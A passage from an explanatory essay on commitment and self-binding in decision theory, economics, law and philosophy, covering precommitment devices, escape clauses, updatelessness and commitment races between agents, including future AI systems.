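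The two tests also disagree about Strotz's problem. In the earlier example, a person plans to wait for the larger reward on day 33 but on day 30 would rather take the smaller one. The plan passes Bratman's test, because on day 33 the person will be glad to have waited. It fails Gauthier's if the person applies the test using their preferences on day 30, because without the plan they would have taken the smaller reward. Bratman's test helps with temptation and Gauthier's with promises, so an agent that accepts only one of them still has a use for penalties in the cases the other would have covered.

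Bratman's condition belongs to a wider theory of planning, which Verbeek defends in *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007). People have little time to think, and they make mistakes under pressure, so they settle some questions in advance and do not reopen them without new information. Verbeek imagines a modern Ulysses who has decided to go home to dinner and must walk past a bar called the Sirens. He expects to prefer the bar when his friends call out to him, but he has reason to distrust a preference formed at that moment, and therefore to let his earlier decision stand. An 11-year-old boy who finds girls repulsive, and expects to like them at 16, has no such reason to distrust his later judgement, so he should not commit himself to avoiding them.

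Critics call this bootstrapping. Deciding to go home changes nothing about the dinner or the bar, so it is hard to see how it could add a reason to go home. Verbeek replies that decisions sometimes do create reasons. For example, a mother with one treat and two equally deserving children decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and Jane on tails. If the coin lands tails, fairness requires her to give the treat to Jane, though she could just as well have chosen the opposite rule. The example works because fairness gives her a reason to stick to whichever rule she chose, but nothing comparable gives anyone a reason to drink a toxin after the money has arrived.

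### Choosing by what an act brings about

On the opposing view, the later self should choose whatever has the best consequences from then on. By the afternoon, the toxin drinker can no longer affect her bank balance, so her earlier plan is irrelevant. According to Verbeek, the philosopher Jon Elster holds that an agent who expects its preferences to change must change its later options. Only a real change in the incentives or in the agent makes a difference. Ulysses could walk home by another street, but merely deciding to walk past the bar would not help him.

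Thoma doubts that a later self owes anything to the earlier self that made the plan. If they are like two people, the later self never agreed to the bargain. She is like someone whose neighbour harvested her field while she was asleep: she may return the favour, but neither fairness nor self-interest requires it. If they are one person, that person has changed her mind, and people may normally change their plans when they change their minds.

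These objections count against the idea of a debt to one's earlier self. They are less damaging to Verbeek's argument, which requires only that the earlier judgement was more reliable. But that argument does not help in the toxin puzzle, because the woman's afternoon judgement that drinking will only make her ill is sound.

### Acting on the best policy

Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a later self a different reason to keep its word. According to Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), the theory starts from the idea that a good decision procedure always gives the same output for the same input. Even an agent that decides to toss a coin will decide to toss it whenever it faces the same problem. Anyone who predicts such an agent well is therefore predicting the output of its procedure. Under the theory,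 the agent should choose as if it were settling that output everywhere, including in other people's predictions.

Parfit's driver predicts what the traveller will do from his decision procedure, and would have left him behind if that procedure led him to refuse to pay. So the traveller pays, although nobody can force him to. By the same reasoning he would drink the toxin, provided that the midnight test accurately predicts whether he will. An agent that chooses by consequences can agree that it would have been better off being like the traveller when it met the driver, but once home it still has no reason to pay.

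The driver does not have to be a perfect judge of who will pay. Suppose the rescue is worth $100,000 to the traveller, the price is $1,000, and the driver is equally good at recognising people who will pay and people who won't. Paying is then the better policy if the driver is right more than about 50.3 per cent of the time. If the driver cannot tell at all, the theory gives the traveller no reason to pay, whereas an enforceable contract would still work as long as the driver could read it.

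An updateless agent applies the idea more generally by following the policy that looked best before it received its information. This can require a terrible act. In a 2019 critique of functional decision theory, William MacAskill imagined an agent that must take one of two boxes. The agent can see that the left box holds a bomb, which will burn it to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there only if she predicted that the agent would take the right box.

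An agent whose policy is to take the left box will almost certainly find no bomb in it and save $100. The policy therefore looks best in advance, unless the agent considers even such a tiny risk of burning to death worse than losing $100. Functional decision theory tells the agent to take the left box even when it can see the bomb inside. MacAskill regards this as a decisive objection. Defenders answer that agents with this policy almost never see a bomb, which is true, but an agent that does see one will burn to death if it follows the policy.

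### Eve and the infinite apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) say they do not think a theory of rationality is flawed if the agents it calls rational need outside help. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, adds numbers to one of their examples, Satan's Apple.

Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. She suffers no penalty for taking finitely many pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from Eden, which she counts as a loss of 10.

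Eve is sure that taking one piece will not influence her later choices. If she is going to take finitely many of the others, she can take the first piece and still stay in Eden. If she is going to take infinitely many, refusing the first piece will not keep her in Eden. Either way, taking it leaves her 1/2 better off. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She could have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden by taking only the first hundred pieces.

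A plan to stop after a million pieces would not help, because she would still have the same reason to take the next one. She would be safe if she could irrevocably bind herself to stop. Even a tiny outside penalty would be enough. If she had to forfeit 0.001 for every piece she took after the tenth, she would stop at ten, with 99.9 per cent of the apple, because the eleventh piece is worth only 1/2048, or about 0.0005, and later ones less.

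Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that agents like Eve are "punished, not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind." They deny that a sequence of choices can be irrational when each choice in it is rational, because people only ever face one decision at a time. To make this easier to accept, they imagine replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece for her. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others, so he does best for her by recommending piece 37.

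Meacham turns their position into a general rule, the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that cannot bind themselves. He then shows that this rule would affect other disputes, including the one between causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about, and evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by what outcome one should expect given that one performs it.

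Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box that holds $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if a near-perfect predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Causal theory recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed. Evidential theory recommends taking only the closed box, and people who do so usually end up richer. Defenders of causal theory point out that evidential theory can also leave its followers poor. If the agent can see into both boxes, both theories recommend taking both, and the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

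Under the Binding Principle, this failure would not count against evidential theory, because an evidential agent that could bind itself before looking would bind itself to take one box. Causal theory would not have the same defence in the original problem if the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, because the agent could not then influence the prediction by binding itself. The principle would therefore strengthen the case for evidential theory against the causal theory that Arntzenius and colleagues hold.

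The ability to bind oneself would also help someone who follows causal decision theory in other cases. In one of Meacham's cases, a man in the desert believes that Death is waiting in whichever of two cities he will go to. Whenever he gets closer to one city, he becomes more confident that Death is there and turns back. He wanders unhappily for hours, which he could have avoided by binding himself to one destination.

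Meacham rejects the principle because an agent that can bind itself has more options and so faces a different problem. A theory's good results for that agent do not justify its advice to an agent that cannot bind itself. He accepts a weaker claim, that a bad result does not count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But other theories can avoid it. His example is cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do, given its initial beliefs and values. This theory permits Eve to stop after finitely many pieces without outside help.

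Meacham's criticism of the principle is convincing, but his alternative, cohesive decision theory, also has an awkward result. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to drink if she goes there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under that theory she should go, even though she will probably drink. She would do better to stay at home, or to give someone a deposit before leaving that she would lose if she drank. An agent that expects to be less than perfectly rational may need outside penalties, even if a perfectly rational agent would not.

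### A reputation with oneself

Economists have also tried to explain how people with weak wills can keep resolutions. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) builds on the psychologist George Ainslie's idea that people treat a lapse as a precedent. In their model, people learn how strong their will is only when they feel a temptation, and later cannot recall accurately how it felt. They remember what they did more reliably, so they judge their willpower by their past behaviour, which gives them a reputation with their own later selves.

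Suppose a smoker has a weekend ahead. Each morning she can smoke as usual, which is worth 4, or try to abstain. If she tries, a craving comes in the evening. Giving in is then worth 7, and holding out is worth 12, which is 16 minus 4 for the discomfort. She would assign these values calmly, in advance. In the morning, temptation makes smoking feel worth 8 instead of 4. In the evening, the discomfort feels like a loss of 5 instead of 4 if she is strong-willed, and 10 if she is weak-willed.

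Holding out gains her 9, so with nothing else at stake she holds out only if she is strong-willed. She will try in the morning only if she expects to get more than 8 from trying. On the last day, that requires at least a 20 per cent chance that she is strong-willed.

Suppose she starts the weekend with that much confidence but is weak-willed. If she gives in on Saturday and remembers it, she will conclude that she is weak-willed and not try on Sunday, so she will get 4 that day instead of 7. If she gives the next day a weight of 0.9, this is a loss of 2.7. Avoiding that loss raises the value of holding out on Saturday from 9 to 11.7, which is more than the 10 she would get from giving in, so she holds out. On Sunday evening she no longer has a reputation to protect, so she gives in.

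The threat works only if she is at least 37 per cent likely to remember a lapse. Bénabou and Tirole think this is why it helps people to write down what they eat or spend, even though a written record doesn't restrict either. But she will also be tempted to forget her lapses or make excuses for them.

Personal rules can become too rigid because people doubt their own excuses. Someone who skips a run because she is ill may wonder later whether she was just being lazy. If she won't accept illness as an excuse, she has to run while ill or lose confidence in herself. A rule without exceptions can still be worthwhile if it keeps a weak-willed person running on ordinary days. In other cases, the weak-willed give in anyway, and the strong-willed punish themselves only to prove that they are not weak. Bénabou and Tirole compare this to the behaviour of misers, workaholics and people with anorexia.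 In their model, such rigidity is more likely when self-confidence is low and excuses are hard to check. Their runner is like the mechanic who avoids a necessary repair because it would look suspicious, except that she is trying to convince herself.

Outside constraints can weaken this kind of self-control, because people learn nothing about their willpower from doing what they had to do. Suppose the smoker initially believes there is an 18 per cent chance that she is strong-willed. If she is free on Saturday, she tries to abstain, and in the model she holds out nine times in ten. Success raises her confidence to 20 per cent, just enough that she sometimes tries again on Sunday. Overall, she tries on Sunday one time in three. If someone locks up her cigarettes on Saturday, she is certain to get through the day, but her confidence stays at 18 per cent and she does not try on Sunday.

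By her calm valuation, the free weekend is worth about 16.3 and the locked weekend 15.6. If her initial confidence were 10 per cent, the free weekend would be worth only about 13.8, and she would be better off with the lock. A deposit large enough to guarantee success on Saturday would have the same effect as the lock. The relapses in the Philippine smoking trial after the penalty ended are consistent with the model, but smokers often relapse anyway. The offer of a contract still seems to have helped somewhat on average.

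Direct evidence for self-reputation is thin. The closest test that Bénabou and Tirole cite is an experiment by Kirby and Guastello. The participants preferred a smaller reward today to a larger one in six days, but reversed that preference when both rewards were ten days further off. The researchers told them that they would face the same choice four more times, at ten-day intervals, and could choose differently each time. A third switched to the larger reward. When the researchers suggested that the present choice would predict the later ones, 46 per cent switched, though the difference could have been chance. When people had to make one choice for the whole series, 84 per cent took the larger rewards. Seeing a choice as a precedent evidently helps some people, but most of those who were free to choose each time still took the smaller, immediate reward.

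### What penalties can do that plans cannot

A penalty works even on an agent that sees no reason to honour its earlier plans, as long as the agent cares about the loss. It can also persuade strangers, since a driver can check a signed contract more easily than he can judge whether a traveller is resolute or follows functional decision theory. A deposit can still be at stake after the final temptation, so it can restrain the smoker on Sunday evening, when her reputation with herself no longer does.

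An agent that can keep to its plans by itself needs nobody to judge whether it failed or to collect a penalty, and it loses no deposit if illness or unemployment makes it fail. It can also commit itself to things that no judge could observe, such as making an honest effort. There is no third party to bribe for its release, but it can release itself without a penalty, and may do so on a bad excuse. The same freedom helps the runner with the stress fracture, because on Verbeek's account new information can end a plan's authority without anyone else's permission.

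## When the later self has learned a good reason to deviate

The runner with the stress fracture will probably rest if she stands to lose a deposit of £50, but she may run on the fracture if the deposit is £50,000. A finite penalty allows the later self to deviate for a good reason only if that reason is strong enough. But an equally strong temptation would also overcome the penalty, because its effect depends only on how much the later self wants to deviate.

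### What gets past a penalty

Suppose an agent adopts a plan and then one of three things happens. There is a 50% chance that the later self is tempted to deviate, which seems worth 40 to it but does 60 of harm by the earlier self's standards. There is a 30% chance that it learns something that makes deviating worth 30 by both selves' standards, and a 20% chance that what it learns makes deviating worth 100 by both. Keeping the plan is always worth 0.

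The table scores four arrangements by the earlier self's standards. The penalty is the expected loss of 48 from the earlier example, and nobody the agent cares about receives the money.

| Arrangement | Temptation (0.5) | Small good reason (0.3) | Large good reason (0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No binding | −60 | 30 | 100 | −1 |
| Absolute ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected penalty of 48 | 0 | 0 | 52 | 10.4 |
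| Perfect escape clause | 0 | 30 | 100 | 29 |

An unbound agent deviates every time, and the harm from temptation slightly outweighs the benefit of acting on good reasons. A ban is barely better, because it also prevents the agent from acting on good reasons. The penalty deters the later self from giving in to temptation but still lets it act on the large reason, at a cost of 48. It also deters the later self from acting on the small reason, which offers less gain than giving in to temptation. Any penalty large enough to deter temptation would therefore deter acting on the small reason too.

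The best penalty here is just above 40, which would bring the average to almost 12. A penalty above 100 has the same effect as a ban. An expected penalty of 35 would be worse than no binding, since the later self would give in to temptation and incur the penalty as well, for an average of −34.5. If the temptation were worth 120 to the later self instead of 40, any penalty large enough to stop the later self from giving in would also stop the later self from acting on either good reason.

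### Escape clauses

The perfect escape clause in the table earns 29 because it excuses every good reason, large or small. But somebody has to tell good reasons from bad ones, and a tempted later self will claim to have a good one. If the judge wrongly excuses a share e of temptations, the clause is worth 29 − 30e. With a judge who is fooled one time in three, it is worth 19. Once e passes 0.62, the agent would do better with the penalty, which doesn't require anyone to judge reasons.

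A judge can be that gullible and still do better than the penalty only because good reasons are common in this example. If four occasions in five were temptations, and the two good reasons split the rest in the same proportions as before, the penalty would do better once the judge wrongly excused more than about 15 per cent of temptations.

Judges can also reject good reasons. If a judge rejects one good reason in five and the agent must then keep the plan, the agent loses 5.8 on average. If the agent may instead deviate and accept the expected penalty of 48, the average loss falls to about 3.7, because the agent can still act on the large reason.

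Checking reasons also costs money. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, studied an agent who knows best how much spending is needed but always wants to spend somewhat more. Whoever sets the rule can pay for an audit that reveals the true need. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule lets the agent spend freely up to a limit and request an audit to go beyond it. Pension plans often work this way, requiring a minimum level of saving but exempting people who can document special circumstances. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, describe the same structure in world trade rules, where governments can set any tariff up to an agreed cap but must have their circumstances verified to exceed it.

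The limit saves the cost of auditing people with modest needs, and the audit above it stops them from getting more by pretending to have large needs. When audits are more expensive, it can be better to audit only middling requests and let the largest through unchecked. The rule must then set the unchecked amount so high that someone with middling needs would not want it. This works only if the rule-maker can commit to spending that will look wasteful afterwards. Halac and Yared show that if it cannot, the limit with an escape clause is the best rule whenever auditing is worthwhile at all.

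### Leaving room for needs that nobody can check

Often no judge can verify the reason, because it consists of how urgently the later self needs something. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked how much freedom the earlier self should then leave. In their model, a person divides a sum between spending now, c, and saving for later, k. Only the later self learns how urgent its present needs are, which the model represents by a number θ. The later self maximises

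θU(c) + βW(k),

where U and W are the utilities of present and future spending, and β, which is below 1 for anyone who is tempted, reduces the weight of the future. The earlier self agrees about θ but would leave out β. It can't pay the later self or charge it according to its needs, but it can remove any options it likes.

Suppose that the sum is £900, that utility is the logarithm of spending, that θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and that β is 0.8. With no restrictions, the later self always spends too much by the earlier self's standards:

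| Urgency θ | Later self would spend | Earlier self would want |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £346 | £300 |
| 1.0 | £500 | £450 |
| 1.5 | £587 | £540 |

The earlier self would never approve of spending more than £540, however urgent the need, so a limit of £540 does it no harm. But the best limit is £500, which amounts to a minimum saving of £400. It binds whenever θ is above 1. The average θ in those cases is 1.25, for which the earlier self would want to spend exactly £500. Under this limit, someone with the most urgent needs spends £40 too little, while someone with the least urgent needs still spends £46 too much. If β were 0.7, the temptation would be stronger and the best limit would fall to about £482.

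Amador and colleagues found that a minimum level of saving is always part of the best arrangement. Whether it is the whole of it depends on how common each level of need is. If F(θ) is the chance that urgency is no greater than θ, and f(θ) is its density, then

F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

must never fall as θ rises towards the level at which the limit binds. The condition holds when every level of need is equally likely, as in the example, and for nearly any distribution when temptation is weak. It fails where the density drops steeply. Suppose the earlier self then forbids a narrow range of spending levels. People who would have chosen an amount within that range must spend a little less or a little more. If most of them are near the bottom of the range, most will spend less, and the earlier self gains.

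When the condition holds, the earlier self needs only a limit, and penalties would be a waste. A penalty beat an absolute ban in the first example partly because deviation there was all or nothing, so a ban could not allow a limited amount. But penalties can also be useful in the savings model. Amador and colleagues found that with three levels of need, the best arrangement may deliberately waste money if the middle level is rare. Ambrus and Egorov show that the best contract in the same model can include penalties for early withdrawal, as many deposit and retirement accounts do. They cite evidence that savers who pay these penalties often do so because they suddenly need cash. Some of the people who forfeited deposits in the savings and smoking trials may also have had good reasons, but a default rate cannot show why people defaulted.

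A limit also has to be enforced, and sometimes only a penalty can do that. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) applies this to governments, which tend to overspend and can ignore any limit if they accept the consequences. In 2015, 92 countries had fiscal rules, up from seven in 1990, but governments keep to the limits only about half the time.

Those breaches do not prove that the rules have failed. Under a condition similar to that of Amador and colleagues, the best rule sets a deficit limit and imposes the harshest available penalty on any breach. If that penalty is weak and severe crises are rare, society does better with a tight limit that governments will break in a crisis than with a loose one they will always respect. If crises are common, the limit should be looser, because the penalties hurt society as well as the government. A harsher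 penalty allows a tighter limit and leads to fewer breaches.

### Paying to break the rule

In 1992, the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed deliberately attaching a penalty to overriding a commitment. A government can keep inflation low by appointing a central banker who dislikes it more than the public does, but such a banker will do too little to support the economy after a bad shock. In Lohmann's model, the government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker but suffers a penalty if it does. The penalty is large enough to deter dismissal in normal times but not in an extreme crisis, so in such a crisis the banker gives way to avoid being dismissed.

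Dismissal would harm the government, so, as with a penalty, only large reasons justify deviating. But the government doesn't have to suffer that harm, because the threat of dismissal is enough. The arrangement works only if the government can't later remove the harm. If it could, the temptation would just move from the bank to the government.

Contract law often allows people to break a promise for a price. Suppose a joiner agrees to sell a table for £1,000 to a buyer who values it at £1,200, and someone else then offers £1,500. If the joiner breaks the contract, a court will make him pay the buyer the £200 she would have gained from the deal, leaving him £300 better off. If the second offer had been £1,100, he would have kept the contract. Legal scholars call the profitable breach efficient because the table goes to the person who values it most and nobody loses. On a view associated with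 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, a contractual duty is only a duty to perform or pay damages.

Damages separate the joiner's good reasons for breach from bad ones well because the buyer loses £200 whatever the reason. When a plan concerns only the agent, the loss depends on the reason for deviating. In the first example, deviating does 60 of harm when the later self is tempted and none when it has a good reason, so no single penalty is right for both cases. Damages also benefit whoever receives them, whereas much of the value of a self-imposed penalty may be lost.

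Many philosophers and lawyers think a promise obliges someone to do more than pay for breaking it. Charles Fried argued in *Contract as Promise* (1981) that someone who makes a promise invites another person to trust him and is therefore bound to do what he promised. In *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007), Seana Shiffrin objected that the law treats payment as an adequate substitute for performance when morality usually does not. The joiner could have asked the buyer to release him, but the buyer could then have demanded a share of the £300, all of which the joiner keeps by breaching.

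Defenders of efficient breach reply that experienced traders know the law and set their prices accordingly, so the joiner promised only to deliver the table or pay damages. This is plausible for two firms, but less so for a customer who expected the table.

### Reasons nobody had thought of

An escape clause is hardest to write when the earlier self has never thought of the reason it would need to cover. Philosophers call this unawareness, which is different from thinking something unlikely. A broad clause may cover unforeseen reasons, but it gives the judge more discretion and the later self more chances to invent an excuse. Halac and Yared mention that Germany's fiscal rule used to allow exceptions for a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Since 2010 it has instead allowed them for natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament must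 approve both the exception and a plan to pay off the extra debt.

A finite penalty has an advantage here because nobody needs to list the reasons that justify incurring it. In the first example, suppose the earlier self has thought of the small good reason but not the large one. A clause that excuses only the small reason is worth 9, and the penalty alone is worth 10.4. Together they are worth 19.4, because the later self can act on the small reason without penalty and incur the penalty to act on the large one.

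New information is not always a good reason to deviate. People who insure their houses and have no fire learn that they could have saved the premium, but that doesn't entitle them to a refund. The test suggested at the start, whether the earlier self would still want the plan if it knew what the later self knows, gives the wrong answer here, because insurance is worth buying only when nobody knows whose house will burn. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, from the research organisation Forethought, applies similar reasoning to binding agreements about a future with very advanced AI. Its basic case for allowing them is that every party improves its prospects by its own standards and nobody else is hurt. A party that later loses can't object merely because it now knows the result.

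A better test is whether the earlier self would have made the same commitment if it had thought of every relevant possibility, without knowing which would come true. Macé, Clifton and Kollin developed this idea at the Center on Long-Term Risk in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), aiming to prevent future AI systems from making disastrous commitments before considering important possibilities.

### Alice and the crazy driver

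Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate the idea with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or dare (drive straight on). Alice loses 10 if they crash, 1 if she swerves while the other driver dares, and nothing if she dares and he swerves. He moves first, but he can predict perfectly how she will respond. He will dare if she would respond by swerving, but he will swerve if she would dare whatever he did. Alice therefore does best to commit to daring.

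But some drivers may be "crazy" and dare whatever they predict Alice will do. If Alice has a chance p of facing one, she loses 10p on average with a policy of always daring. With a policy of swerving if the other driver dares, she loses 1, because both kinds of driver will then dare. She should therefore choose the swerving policy if p is more than one in ten.

Suppose Alice commits to daring before it occurs to her that such drivers exist. She then sees the other driver dare, which she had thought impossible, and realises that he may be crazy. A "closed-minded" agent ignores the discovery and keeps its commitment. An "open-minded" agent asks what probability it should have given to crazy drivers at the outset, had it thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. If the probability is 0.3, an open-minded Alice swerves, because always daring would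 have lost her 3 on average.

If the answer is 0.05, she keeps going and crashes, because always daring would have meant an expected loss of only 0.5. An agent that chose the better outcome from that point on would swerve in both cases, so open-mindedness preserves much of the firmness of an updateless agent. But an open-minded agent needs a way to decide what probability it should have given to something it had never considered. Macé and colleagues leave that question open. One popular rule preserves the relative probabilities of the possibilities the agent already knew about, but critics point out that a discovery can be evidence about those too.

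A penalty for swerving would not help Alice distinguish the two kinds of driver. Once the other driver dares, swerving saves her 9 whichever kind he is. An expected penalty below 9 would not hold her to her commitment, and one above 9 would make her crash into a crazy driver.

Open-mindedness can also be exploited. If a normal driver knows that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers, he can dare to make her think of them. She then loses 1 to someone who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy it now thinks would have been best from the start. They consider an agent that refuses to reconsider whenever doing so would make it exploitable, but reject this approach because it gives too much weight to exploitation. In this game, that agent would always dare, even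 if it came to think that half of all drivers were crazy.

### Learning more or standing firm

Martín Soto, who has worked on updateless agents, regards this as a case of a general trade-off. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can respond better to its situation, but anyone who can predict its responses can influence the agent by choosing what it sees. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who will swerve whenever the other drives straight in effect lets the other driver decide who swerves.

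Soto argues that an agent can't solve the problem by learning everything and then ignoring whatever made it exploitable. If it chooses what to ignore in light of what it has learned, others can influence that choice too, while choosing beforehand may exclude something it badly needs to know. Defenders of updatelessness reply that an updateless agent need not fear information, because it can decide in advance how to respond to anything it might learn. Soto accepts this, but points out that the agent decides from its initial beliefs, which may be wrong or incomplete. He thinks agents may still find many practical ways to cooperate, though no rule will suit every set of initial beliefs.

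The trade-off can give agents a reason to commit themselves before they have thought much. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo 2019) describes agents that care only about the consequences of their actions from now on. They will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will themselves give in to any credible threat. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins. An agent loses if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own. It may learn of it just by thinking carefully about what the other will do, so the winner need not be the one that commits earlier by the clock.

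If both throw away their steering wheels before learning what the other has done, they crash. Kokotajlo also gives an example in which two AI systems clash though neither means to be aggressive. Each resolves to punish anyone who makes unfair demands, but they have adopted different standards of fairness from bargaining theory. Suppose they have £100 to divide and the second has no use for more than £50. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives each of them £50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about £67 for the first and £33 for the second. If each holds out for the solution that favours it, their demands total about £117, and each considers the other's demand unfair.

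Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents might fail to foresee this and commit to something more sensible, because the pressure to commit early works against the thinking they would need to do so. All of them would gain if everyone waited to learn more, but each gains by committing before the others. He answers the objection that ruinous threats are rare among people by saying that software might commit itself much more easily and credibly than a person can, and might have less reason to worry about its reputation. He is not certain that the problem is large. He recalls once resolving to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he could not bind himself to it.

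An open-minded agent could revise a hasty commitment, so committing hastily would be less dangerous. But others have less reason to yield to a commitment that the agent may revise. The normal driver, for example, exploits Alice's willingness to reconsider. Macé and colleagues accept that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to make itself closed-minded, for instance because others can predict a fixed policy more easily. Critics add that open-mindedness does not end the race to commit, since an agent can still commit to something outrageous to change what others consider possible. Defenders of open-mindedness answer that an open-minded agent yields only where it would have chosen to yield had it been fully aware from the start.

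Another proposal is a compulsory delay between announcing a commitment and being bound by it. Each agent could see what the others had announced and then confirm or withdraw its own commitment. This would prevent some crashes, but agents might race to influence one another during the delay, and an announcement they can still withdraw is less of a threat.

Escape clauses have the same weakness whenever somebody gains from their use. Suppose Schelling's house buyer adds a term to his bet that excuses him if a surveyor values the house at more than $16,000. This would ruin his bargaining position, because the seller now has a reason to find a generous surveyor. A runner who may stop if an X-ray shows a fracture faces no such opponent, so her escape clause may weaken her commitment very little.

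## Whether the earlier self may bind the later one

An escape clause protects a runner who still wants to be healthy and has learned that running will harm her, but it doesn't help someone who no longer wants what the plan was for. Suppose a woman of 25 stakes £10,000 on never working for a bank, and at 40, without being ill, tempted or misinformed, she wants to work for one. She was using her own freedom and her own money when she made the stake. If she counts as the same person at 40, she agreed to the penalty herself. Otherwise, she is being threatened with a penalty that someone else set up without asking her.

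### Which self to help

Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, considered the question from a bystander's position. He recalled a scene in an early film of *Moby Dick* in which a blacksmith cauterises the stump of Captain Ahab's leg with a hot iron. Ahab knows what an untreated wound will do, but he begs in plain words not to be burned. Three sailors hold him down anyway, and afterwards he shows no sign of resenting it.

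Schelling first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors later. He then came to doubt that his thanks would prove the sailors right, since they would not do so if the sailors had hurt somebody else to save him. He also imagined Ahab surviving and then learning that his other leg was infected. Ahab might take back his thanks, for fear that the sailors would treat them as permission to do it again. Schelling concluded that he could not weigh Ahab's hour of agony against the rest of Ahab's life, any more than he could weigh one man's pain against another man's death. He still sided with the Ahab who wanted to live, but he described this as taking sides. He noticed a similar bias in his views on getting up in the morning, because he wrote only when he was awake.

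One way to avoid taking sides is to find out which self is the real one. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Schelling mentions a test from Jon Elster, who observed that usually only one self plans ahead and tries to restrict the other, while the other thinks only about the present episode. Elster suggested treating the planner as the authentic self. The crew could use this test to pick the Ulysses who gave the orders, because he had thought about the whole voyage, while the one straining at the ropes thinks only about the song.

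The test is less useful when both selves plan. The woman of 40 has thought about her career at least as carefully as the woman of 25 had. Schelling suspected that the search for an authentic self might be a mistake. A patient may beg every night to be allowed to die and be glad every midday that nobody listened. If both feelings are genuine, the problem is how to be fair to two selves with opposite needs.

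American law, as Schelling described it, mostly refused to help either self bind the other. It enforced promises to other people but not vows, which have no recipient. Schelling could agree to pay a residential weight-loss camp only if it kept him there, but the camp could not legally hold him once he asked to leave. If Dr Jekyll asked to be locked up, his keepers would still have to release him when Mr Hyde asked to be let out. An army recruit could not walk away, because the army had its own interest in the contract.

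Schelling imagined laws that would change this. People might authorise the police to search their homes for cigarettes, or join a list of customers it would be illegal to serve alcohol. But the wrong self might act first and use the law to protect its power. People might also bind themselves under pressure. A Los Angeles judge had offered probation instead of six months in jail to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to be sterilised. If couples could renounce divorce when they applied for a marriage licence, Schelling asked, who would believe that they had done so voluntarily? He favoured cautious experiments, and tended to think the dangers were smallest where the government was not the enforcer.

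### The Russian nobleman

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them and asks her to revoke the document.

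Most people believe that a person of sound mind can cancel a promise made to him. If a smoker makes a friend promise never to give her cigarettes, her later begging may not cancel the promise, because addiction clouds her judgement. But the middle-aged Russian may be thinking clearly. If he is, then on the usual view his wife is free of her promise unless he is in some sense no longer the man she made it to. Parfit compares her position to that of someone who promised a dying man to help his children, a promise that still binds because only the dead man could have cancelled it.

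Whether the comparison holds depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On what Parfit calls the Simple View, identity is a further fact beyond continuity of body and mind. On the Complex View, identity consists only in those continuities, and the psychological connections can be strong or weak. When they are very weak, it becomes natural to speak of an earlier and a later self. Parfit thinks the Complex View makes the wife's attitude easier to defend, though it doesn't prove her right.

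Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that if the middle-aged husband is a different self from the young man, and so cannot release his wife, then the young man had no authority to bind him either. If people can bind only themselves by their promises, the young man had no right to sign away the husband's land. He was entitled to give away only what he himself would inherit, and if he were still a socialist when he inherited it, he would not ask for it back.

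A defender of the young man could reply that the later self owns the estates only because he is the son due to inherit them. If he rejects the signature as a stranger's, it is hard to see why he should keep the stranger's inheritance. But this argument gives the earlier self only an equal claim to the land, not a better one.

Beck adds that twenty years will have changed the wife too. If she is also a new self, she no longer has to keep her promise, or her marriage vows. And if her young husband's disappearance is like a death, she is his widow, and cannot give the consent that the document requires from his wife. Parfit can avoid these absurdities by treating the change as partial. But then the husband keeps part of his power to release her, because she made her promise to the whole man, and he still has many of that man's memories and traits.

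Thoma's objection to debts between selves therefore applies here too. Either the young man is deciding how somebody else will live, or he is one person who later changes his mind. Anyone who defends self-binding needs a reason to prefer the earlier decision other than that it came first.

### Distrusting one's future morals

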